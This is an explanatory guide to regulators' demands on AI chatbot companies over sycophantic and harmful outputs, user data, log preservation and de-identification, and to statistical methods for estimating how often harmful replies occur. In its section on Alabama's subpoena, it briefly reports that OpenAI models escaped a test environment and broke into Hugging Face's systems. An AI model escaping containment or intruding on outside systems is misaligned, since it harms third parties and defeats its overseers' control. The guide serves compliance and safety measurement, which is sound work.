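On 9 December 2025, a coalition of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike the FTC, which had asked what companies had done, the attorneys general made sixteen requests about what companies should do and wanted a commitment to all of them by 16 January 2026. Their main concern was sycophantic outputs and "delusional" outputs, and they define "delusional" broadly. They warn that a company without adequate safeguards may be violating state law.

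Several requests concern how companies are organised internally. The attorneys general want written policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, with mandatory training for the people whose feedback trains the models, and policies against manipulative design. They want companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, make named executives responsible, and link staff performance measures to safety. They also ask for protected ways for employees and contractors to raise concerns.

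Other requests would make evidence public. Companies would test models before release and publish the results. They would also report their datasets and the areas where models might show bias or sycophancy, and undergo independent audits that regulators could review. Outside researchers could test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Companies would also keep a public log of incidents, publish response times (for example, 24 hours for high-risk outputs) and release summary statistics on complaints about sycophancy.

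The remaining requests concern what users experience. The attorneys general want a permanent warning on the screen where people type, a recall procedure for products whose dangerous outputs the company cannot stop, and direct notice to anyone who has received a potentially harmful output. For children, they want conversations suited to the child's age and safeguards against outputs that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents. They also want the company to publish a protocol for when it will alert parents, police or mental health professionals.

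A company that agrees to these requests will need records to show that it is complying. To prove that it responds within 24 hours, it must record when it detected each problem and when it acted. Notifying users directly is harder, because the company has to find the harmful outputs and work out who received them. A company with 500 confirmed cases and 480 delivered notices could report 96% coverage of the cases it found, but it would not know how many people received harmful outputs that it never found.

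The companies' first public reactions were brief. OpenAI said it shared the attorneys general's concerns, was reviewing their letter, and was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support, according to The Epoch Times' *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. Microsoft declined to comment. The attorneys general had asked the companies to email their replies to four named officials, so a company could answer in full without the public seeing its reply.

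### The demands of 2026

A coalition of states served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June 2026, and it is known only from press accounts. *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general sent it. The article's unnamed source said it covered advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, and internal policies. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively. The list of subjects doesn't show whether the states want summaries, random samples or every document, so it is a poor basis for estimating the work of responding.

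Alabama's August 2026 demand to OpenAI is public, but it concerns model testing rather than conversations with users. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, from the state's chief counsel, Robertson, makes sixteen requests under Alabama's deceptive trade practices law. They cover the people and systems involved, how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, its safety measures, the harm to anyone affected, and any similar incidents. OpenAI must also identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, not just the July tests.

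Many of Alabama's requests are for "all" documents or materials, and "relating to" means relevant in any way. The FTC's order is longer, but it more often lets a company answer with a description and a selection of documents. But Alabama asks mostly about one event and others like it, so a company could find most of the relevant people in a few days, whereas the FTC's questions about complaints could involve every product team.

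The civil investigative demands that the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 run to more than 50 pages each, Curi reported, citing one unnamed source. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but gave no further details, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI again promised to engage constructively. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic in the reports. With both marketing materials and incident records, the FTC could compare a company's safety claims with what the company knew when it made them.

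In the table, "not reported" means that the press accounts do not mention the subject, which the demand itself may still cover.

| Subject | FTC order, September 2025 | State attorneys general, December 2025 | States' subpoena, June 2026 (Méndez and Seetharaman) | Alabama, August 2026 (Robertson) | FTC demands, October 2026 (Curi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Metrics, thresholds and approvals for each version | Test before release and publish results | Not reported | Safety measures and oversight for model tests | Safeguards |
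| Monitoring | Methods, staff and changes | Publish detection and response times | Not reported | How OpenAI discovered the intrusion | Safeguards |
| Incidents | Date, age group and action for each harmful output | Public log and notice to users | Not reported | All records of the July intrusion and similar events | Security incidents |
| Complaints from users | Monthly counts and the complaints | Summary statistics | Not reported | No request | Not reported |
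| Staff concerns | All related documents | Reporting channels and protection | Not reported | Names and all related documents | Not reported |
| Rejected safeguards | Reasons for rejection | No request | Not reported | No specific request | Not reported |
| Marketing and warnings | Each materially different claim | Permanent on-screen warning | Advertising | No request | Marketing materials |
| Age | Separate figures for users under 25 | Protections for children | Minors and seniors | No request | Not reported |
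| Personal data | Collection, use and sharing | No request | Consumer and health data | No request | Privacy policies |
| Engagement and revenue | Usage and income | Keep revenue out of safety decisions | Engagement and retention | No request | Not reported |
| Outside organisations | Studies the company has accessed | Independent audits and tests | Not reported | No request | Separate demands planned |

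### Preparing a response

The company first has to suspend automatic deletion of relevant records and tell staff to keep their messages. The FTC counts drafts, instant messages and files on employees' own devices as documents if they concern the company's work. An AI company should also keep old system prompts, model versions and classifier settings, with the dates each was in use. Without them, it may be unable to explain why a teenager received a particular reply in 2024.

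In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a letter may be enough to trigger it. On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 others asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material about the July intrusion. They warned of spoliation sanctions, the penalties a court can impose for losing or destroying evidence. Alabama's subpoena later that month covered much of the same material. If preservation conflicts with a promise to delete users' chats, the company should tell the regulator early and in writing.

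The next step is to find out where the answers are. A spreadsheet works well, with a row for each part of each question and columns for the person responsible, the system that holds the data, the dates it covers and anything missing. The FTC's order gives the company 14 days to identify each question it cannot fully answer because someone else has the information, and to provide that person's or organisation's name and address. For example, a company that built its chatbot on another developer's model may have to refer the FTC to that developer for the original training and test records.

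The company should use the same two weeks to discuss the scope of the demand. The FTC's order requires a meeting with its staff and encourages companies to suggest narrower searches that would still meet the agency's needs. For the log of 3.65 million flagged conversations a year, a company might offer complete monthly totals by age group, every case that a person confirmed as serious, and a random sample of 2,000 of the rest. That sample would estimate the share of false alarms to within about 2 percentage points. A specific proposal like this is more persuasive than a general complaint about the workload. The company should get any agreed change in writing and keep track of the deadline, because the FTC's rules normally allow only 20 days to file a formal petition to narrow or cancel a demand.

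Once the company has settled the scope, it needs to record how it produced each figure, including the database query, the date and the definitions. If the safety team counts every harmful message and the product team counts every conversation that contains one, a conversation with 12 harmful messages could be reported as 12 cases or as one. The company has to make clear in its response which count it used. The FTC also asks for all documents the company relied on to prepare its answers, so it may see the working papers.

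Some documents will be privileged, meaning the law protects them from disclosure, usually because they contain confidential legal advice or a lawyer's preparation for a case. The company must list what it withholds in a searchable log, explain each claim of privilege and hand over the parts that aren't privileged. Copying a lawyer into an email does not make an ordinary safety test privileged. Companies should therefore keep routine test reports separate from legal advice about them, which also makes the log much shorter.

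The FTC has said it will report companies' confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It will generally give ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked "confidential", though the law allows exceptions. In its order, the FTC also tells companies to contact its staff before sending sensitive personal or health information, and points them to the federal law that restricts disclosure of electronic communications. Removing names from a complaint may not conceal who it is about if a mother has described her son's school, illness and date of death.

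Almost every company will have gaps, and the FTC's order requires companies to give the information they have and explain how and why an answer is incomplete. For example, a company might write, "We did not record age groups before March 2024. Earlier complaint counts are totals for all users." The company should distinguish between a problem it looked for and did not find, a problem it never looked for, and records it no longer has. Writing "0" for all three would be misleading. Alabama goes further on lost documents, with Robertson requiring OpenAI to describe each one and, if it was destroyed, to explain who was responsible and when, how and why it happened.

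The official who signs should be able to trace every important number to its source before swearing to the report. Alabama requires an affidavit too, and it expects OpenAI to add new documents as they turn up. OpenAI has received all five demands in the table, so it needs one set of definitions and one record of what it has told each authority. If it reports 400 serious incidents to the FTC and 250 to New York, there may be a good explanation, such as different dates or age groups, but OpenAI should include it in the response before anyone asks.

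## Documenting what data the product collects and keeps

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs. A company may store these conversations, summarise them, train models on them or pass them to other companies, and regulators want to know which of these it does. Specification 22 of the FTC's 2025 order covers this subject.

### What specification 22 asks for

The FTC defines personal information broadly to include names, email addresses, health data, everything a user types, the chatbot's replies, and anything the company infers from them. A company that lists only "name, email and payment details" has left out the most sensitive data.

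Inferences the product stores about users need their own entries in the documentation. Suppose a teenager writes that she can't sleep before exams, and the system stores the note "anxious, probably aged 15 to 17". The company has to describe that type of note and answer the same questions about it as about the original message.

| What the FTC asks about | What the answer should contain | How to check it |
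|---|---|---|
| Categories | Every type of personal information, with sample data fields | Compare the list with the live databases |
| Summaries and inferences | Memory notes, estimated ages, mood or risk labels | Chat from a test account and find every record it creates |
| Source and purpose | Where the data comes from and why the company uses it | Trace which programs read each field |
| Storage | Locations, and copies made for product development | Search every system for a unique test phrase |
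| Retention | How long the company keeps each category, and why | Find the oldest record in each database |
| Deletion | The tools, who can use them, and how long data remains afterwards | Delete test chats and search again after the deadline |
| Access | Who can read the data, and for what purpose | Compare permission lists with access logs |
| Sharing and sale | Each recipient and its purpose | Compare contracts with the data actually sent |

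The company must also describe how it monitors and audits access, date each material change in its practices, and explain any differences in how those practices apply to subscribers, other registered users and people without accounts. It must hand over any privacy impact assessments, which are written analyses of a project's privacy risks. Other specifications cover what the company tells users about their data, and complaints from users and staff. The FTC can therefore compare the company's promises with its account of its practices and with the complaints.

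### Checking the answers against the running system

A data-flow map is a good place to start. It traces a message from the user's phone to every place a copy ends up, such as the conversation database, the memory feature, the safety classifiers, error logs, backups and outside suppliers. Engineers should draw the map from the code and the live databases, because a map drawn from the privacy policy would repeat any errors in the policy.

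Testers can then open ordinary accounts and tell the chatbot invented facts, such as "my aunt Zebulina breeds alpacas in Turku". Real users are unlikely to have typed that sentence, so a search for it should find only copies of the test message. Testers should use free, paid and teenage accounts on the live product, because a development copy may have different settings. They should also search by account number for labels and summaries, since a note such as "interested in farming" won't contain the original phrase.

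A tester can see what an app sends out by routing a phone's traffic through a computer that records it. The recording might show that an advertising company's tracking code receives the title of each chat, but it can't show what the chatbot company's own servers later send to others. Even if an outside tester finds no sharing, the company needs its server records and supplier contracts to prove that it shares nothing.

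To test deletion, the team might delete 300 test chats, wait until the promised deadline and search every system on the map. If it finds none of them, the true failure rate is probably below about 1%, assuming the test chats are typical. The search has to include records derived from the chats. In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million to settle a US government case over children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant. The government alleged, among other things, that Amazon had kept written transcripts after parents asked it to delete their children's data.

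A company's data practices often stop matching its privacy policy because nobody tells the lawyers who maintain the policy about routine changes, such as an engineer adding an analytics tool or a product team launching a memory feature. A company can catch most of these cases by asking, before each release, whether the change creates a new copy, a new use or a new recipient of user data.

### Memory, training and sensitive data

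Memory features make deletion harder to prove. A user may delete a conversation about a miscarriage while a note about it stays in the chatbot's memory. A tester can delete the conversation, start another and ask what the chatbot remembers. If it mentions the miscarriage, the deletion was incomplete. The tester still has to check the memory database if it doesn't, because a model may not mention everything the system has stored.

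Companies also differ in whether they train models on conversations by default. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it doesn't train on business customers' data by default and that consumers can control in settings how their chats are used. A company that trains on chats unless users opt out should record when each user changed the setting, and should be able to show that its training data excludes the chats covered by an opt-out. It can also check this with opted-out test accounts, whose invented phrases should never appear in a training set. Deleting a chat does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

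HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't protect what users tell a consumer chatbot about their health, though many assume it does. The FTC Act does apply to consumer chatbots. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep health information private and then shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. Even an email address can reveal something about a person's health if it comes from a list of therapy customers.

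The FTC asks companies how they make money from user data, including by using, sharing or selling it. A company could truthfully say "We don't sell your conversations" while using the topics of those conversations to choose advertisements. One way to check is to set up pairs of test accounts that are identical except that one is used to discuss pregnancy, and compare the advertisements shown to each. A consistent difference would be good evidence that the conversations affect the advertising. Even if there is no difference, the company should list the data its advertising system receives.

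The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires a parent's verifiable consent to collect data from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at those children and to services whose operators know they are collecting a child's data. The FTC's 2025 changes to the COPPA rule require opt-in parental consent for targeted advertising and tighten the limits on retention and sharing, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI 'Companion' Makers on Kids' Safety*. Companies covered by the rule need a written retention policy for children's data and can't keep the data indefinitely. The FTC also said that giving a child's data to another company to train AI would normally need separate consent. COPPA doesn't cover teenagers, but a false promise about their data can still be deceptive. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes allegations about children's data.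 Age checks can require a company to collect more data about children.

### Italy's cases against Replika and OpenAI

Replika is a companion chatbot that users can set up as a friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped Replika's US maker, Luka, from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante then asked Luka what data it collected, where and for how long it stored the data, and whether it used the data for training. The Garante's decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), compares Luka's answers with the privacy policy in force in February 2023.

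Luka told the Garante that it used chats both to converse with users and to improve its model, but its privacy policy did not distinguish these purposes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data, and the policy gave none for improving the model. Under the policy, users also consented to the transfer of their data to the United States. Luka told the Garante that it made no transfers as EU rules define them, because it collected the data directly from users, although it stored the data on Amazon's servers in the United States. The Garante found the policy likely to mislead.

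Luka said that it kept data for "as long as it deems reasonably necessary", which nobody could test. A better answer would state how many days it keeps each category of data. The privacy policy gave no retention period either, and the Garante found that the version Luka published in February 2024 still didn't give one.

Luka did have an impact assessment that separated the two purposes and named a legal basis for each. But the document was undated and unsigned, so it could not show that Luka had done this work before February 2023. Luka also said that it removed identifying details from snippets of conversation before using them to improve the model, so it used no personal data for that purpose. Whether that is true depends entirely on how well the removal worked. The Garante left the lawfulness of the training to a separate inquiry.

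The Garante also found that Replika had lacked age checks. It fined Luka €5 million, according to its May 2025 press release, *AI*. The Garante's website lists Luka's appeal as pending.

In December 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and told people too little about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator also accused OpenAI of failing to report a data breach, check users' ages and run a public information campaign that the regulator had ordered.

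In March 2026 a judge in Rome annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case (Colla, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of that country. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that recognition. The judge held that an unfinished case had to move to Ireland regardless of when the violations took place.

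The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, the underlying questions now fall, at least in principle, to the Irish authority. It would therefore be wrong to cite the judgment as approval of OpenAI's data practices, or the annulled decision as proof of a violation.

Luka had also claimed an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead. Luka gave no company name, address or registration document, and the Garante rejected the claim. A company that wants to deal with one European authority should have this evidence ready before a regulator opens a case.

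### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

Privacy law encourages companies to delete data they no longer need, but a company facing a lawsuit has to preserve evidence. OpenAI has faced this conflict over its logs in the copyright litigation brought by the New York Times and other publishers. That case is about copying rather than user safety, but a consumer protection case could depend on the same kind of logs.

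In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" of ChatGPT's output logs. She asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's later responses did not say whether it had taken, or would take, steps to do so. On 13 May she ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). A company that brings a workable, narrower plan to such a hearing might avoid such a broad order.

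OpenAI said the order conflicted with its commitment to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. Its deletion policy already had an exception for legal requirements, without which the order would have made the 30-day commitment false.

The publishers feared that deleted chats would include evidence of copying. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The two sides later agreed that OpenAI's general duty to preserve data would end on 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order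 to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI kept the data it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains the publishers had identified.

The next dispute was over how many logs the publishers could see. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In November 2025, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI had drawn them at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

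In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim of word-for-word copying. In an earlier letter to the court, the company compared the order to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. OpenAI wanted to select the relevant logs instead.

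The publishers' best argument for a random sample is that it shows how often copying happens, whereas a selection of relevant logs would leave out conversations without copying. A regulator who wants to know how often a chatbot encourages self-harm needs ordinary conversations for the same reason. Wang thought users had enough protection from the removal of identifying details and a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with evidence. Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), and OpenAI complied. In March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

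OpenAI might have avoided much of this dispute by collecting less data and keeping it for less time, but a company that keeps almost nothing will struggle to disprove an allegation about its product. A reasonable compromise is to keep different records for different periods. For example, a company might delete ordinary chats after 30 days but keep a small random sample for a year, confirmed serious incidents for three years, and monthly totals for longer. It should write down its reasons and tell users about the exceptions.

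### What regulators can learn from de-identified conversations

De-identification means removing or masking details that could reveal who someone is. OpenAI (2025) told the court that de-identifying 20 million records was technically complicated. Names and phone numbers are fairly easy to find, but the remaining details can still identify someone. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticised the court for assuming that anonymising chats would keep them private.

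Redacting too much from logs can ruin them as evidence. The publishers complained that OpenAI had made billions of redactions, which hid the names of news outlets and journalists and made the logs hard to search, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. In a safety investigation, a tool that masks every phone number would also mask the suicide helpline's number, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the chatbot had given it.

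If a company gives every conversation a new random code, a child who mentions suicide in 50 conversations looks like 50 different people. Using one code per user shows that the conversations came from the same person, but it makes the child easier to identify because each conversation adds details. The company could reduce that risk by letting investigators read the linked conversations on a secure computer without taking copies. Investigators would also need the user's age group, the approximate date and the product version.

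Another approach is to have software read the conversations and show people only overall patterns. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In Anthropic's test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

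A regulator could use this kind of analysis to learn what people use a chatbot for, including uses that nobody thought to ask about. It might show, for example, that many users discuss eating disorders late at night. It is much less useful for judging how the chatbot replied. A summary such as "user seeks support with dieting" could describe a careful conversation or a dangerous one, and accuracy in identifying topics is weak evidence of accuracy in identifying harm. The analysis can also hide rare problems. If the system only reports groups of at least 1,000 conversations, 400 dangerous ones may be counted as part of a larger group called "health advice".

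The regulator also has to trust the company's model, its instructions and its choice of minimum group size. To test them, investigators could randomly sample conversations from each of several groups and read the originals under a protective order. They should also sample conversations from the groups that the system discarded.

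## Measuring how often a harmful behaviour occurs

A few conversations can prove that a chatbot has encouraged self-harm, but not how often it does so. To find that out, a company has to estimate prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages affected by the behaviour over a stated period. The company should define the behaviour and choose the unit and period before it sees any results. Otherwise it could try several combinations and publish whichever gave the lowest rate.

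### Defining the behaviour

"Harmful reply" is too vague to count. A usable definition for the "safe for teens" chatbot might be: "The user says they want to hurt themselves, and the chatbot's next reply neither offers a crisis resource nor encourages them to contact another person." The company also needs written rules for borderline cases, such as song lyrics, jokes and history essays about suicide.

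The definition should make clear whether it covers the user's condition or the chatbot's behaviour. To judge a safeguard, a regulator usually needs to know what share of the users who mention suicide get a bad reply, because that describes the product. The share of all users who mention suicide is mostly information about the users.

Actual harm is much harder to count, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may develop over months. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues therefore recommend counting risky behaviour in the chatbot's replies. They define eight such behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. A company can find these in its logs, but because their rate doesn't measure how often users are injured, it would not by itself prove the substantial injury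 that an unfairness case requires.

### Choosing the unit and the period

The same failures can produce very different percentages, depending on which conversations are counted. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of its authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The study found three conversations in which a user discussed self-harm and received no crisis resources. That is 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that an AI model had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-harm, and 3.75% of the 80 that clinicians confirmed after Ash's own safety classifier had missed them. The lowest figure measures how common the failure is across the product, but it is a poor guide to how Ash treats people who mention self-harm.

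Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 38,000 of these were requests for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those requests, or about 0.5% of the 639,000 conversations. Both percentages are correct, but either one alone could easily mislead a reader.

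The measurement period matters most when the rate is a share of users. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they are different people each week.

### Drawing the sample

The company should draw a random sample from all the conversations the claim covers, not from complaints or flagged conversations. A random sample of conversations gives heavy users more weight, so a company that wants to measure the share of users affected should sample users instead and examine all their conversations from the period.

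Exclusions from the sample also need explaining. They might include temporary chats, conversations with attachments or users who have opted out of model training. A teenager might well choose a temporary chat to talk about suicide, so leaving those chats out could lower the measured rate.

Measuring a rare behaviour requires a large sample. Suppose the company reads 3,000 random conversations and finds no harmful replies. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05), so the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. This is an example of the rule of three: if a sample contains no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the sample size. To rule out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 random conversations with no harmful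 replies.

### Labelling by people

At least two qualified people should label each conversation in the sample independently, without seeing the classifier's output. A third can settle disagreements. In the Ash study, clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 conversations (97%), and a third clinical psychologist decided the other 11.

Raw agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two labellers read 1,000 conversations, each marks 10 as harmful, and only five of those are the same. They agree on 99% of the conversations, mostly because nearly all are obviously harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

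kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement here, so kappa is only about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Companies should report both raw agreement and kappa. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), for example, reports 87.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.80 for a check on how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users.

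Low agreement often means the definition is unclear. For a 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic revised its definitions and prompts until people and the model agreed more than 80% of the time. This is sensible, but the company should then measure agreement again on new conversations, because it adjusted the definitions to fit the old ones.

### Running a classifier

People can't read millions of conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a small OpenAI team reviewing disturbing ChatGPT messages could not keep up with them. Companies therefore use classifiers, which are often language models with written instructions for grading conversations.

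Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The company estimates both by comparing the classifier's answers with human labels. The company has to label some cases the classifier did not flag, because otherwise it can't estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

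A classifier with low sensitivity can make an unsafe product look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that missed most defects in a live system, warns that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true defect rate.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. Akpinar and colleagues' best system combined a lightweight classifier with an AI judge that checked its flags. It averaged 86% precision and 76% recall on a test set built to contain many risky replies. In ordinary traffic, where such replies are rarer, the same system would have lower precision.

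### Correcting the classifier's errors

If the company knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the observed rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to AI judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a product has one million users and 0.07% of them, or 700, show signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. The company's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%.

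| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing signs of an emergency | 700 | 630 |
| Not showing signs | 999,300 | about 4,997 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,627 |

Only about 11% of the flags are correct. The observed rate is 0.563%, eight times the true rate. Applying the formula to the observed rate recovers the true rate: (0.00563 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%.

But the formula works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. If the company assumed 99.4% instead of 99.5%, the corrected rate would be −0.04%, which is impossible. If it assumed 99.6%, the corrected rate would be 0.18%, more than twice the true rate. The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the assumed false positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. A company that gets a negative rate should not report zero, because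 the result means its classifier can't measure a behaviour this rare.

The uncertainty follows from the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues give for the corrected rate:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/h + r² × s(1 − s)/k] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n users, r is the corrected rate, s is the classifier's sensitivity and c is its specificity. People have labelled h harmless users and k harmful ones to estimate s and c. When r is close to zero, the middle term is the largest, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. In the example, 2,000 labelled harmless users and 200 harmful ones would give a 95% margin of about ±0.35 percentage points, five times the rate. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 points would take more than 100,000 labelled harmless users.

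Having people check the flags is usually much cheaper and doesn't require knowing the specificity. If reviewers read the conversations of 1,000 users chosen at random from the 5,627 flagged and confirm 112, the company can estimate that between about 520 and 740 of the flags are right. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% accounts for the cases the classifier missed and gives a true rate of roughly 0.06% to 0.08%.

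The estimate still depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which is hard to estimate for rare behaviours. The 70 missed users are among more than 994,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would probably contain one or none. The company could also search complaints and run a second classifier that flags more readily, though cases found this way may not be typical of those the first classifier misses.

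The Ash study's good result is weak evidence because it rests on only six relevant conversations. Clinicians read 600 random conversations, found six about suicide or self-harm, and confirmed that Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit of 0.5% for failures across all conversations. But a chatbot that failed in 39% of conversations about suicide or self-harm would still have about a 5% chance of getting six out of six right (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The AI judge also flagged all six, but the 95% interval for its sensitivity ran from 54% to 100%. It flagged five other conversations that the clinicians considered harmless, so only 6 of its 11 flags were right.

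### Reporting an interval

Without confidence intervals, readers may mistake chance differences between rates for real ones. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) compared chatbots' advice to victims of technology-based abuse, using 50 responses from each. Damaging guidance appeared in 24% of responses from Claude and 16% from Google's Gemini. The 95% confidence intervals were 14% to 37% and 8% to 29%, so the test couldn't show which was safer.

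The interval has to cover uncertainty about the classifier as well as the sample. It also has to allow for clustering, since 50 harmful messages to one child are much weaker evidence about the whole product than one to each of 50 children. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, handles both problems by redrawing whole papers at random 10,000 times, varying the classifier's error rates each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A chatbot company could do the same by redrawing users, each with all their messages, instead of papers.

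A defensible result might read: "In March 2026, an estimated 0.07% of active users (95% interval 0.05% to 0.10%) received at least one reply that met our definition." The company should attach the definition, the sampling rules, the labellers' agreement and the classifier's measured accuracy.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many users showed signs of three problems and how much a model update had improved ChatGPT's replies.

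| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in production | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies in expert review, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

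Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the rates in the first row to ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered more than 800 million. It got 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million expressing suicidal intent and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment, and called the numbers "disturbingly large in absolute terms". These totals count users rather than failures, and ChatGPT may have replied well to many of them. OpenAI also said that the three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

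OpenAI wrote detailed guides that described the signs of each problem and good and bad replies, and mental health clinicians reviewed its definitions. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier models. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree on roughly a quarter of replies, a change of a few percentage points means little unless the same people rated both models using the same rules.

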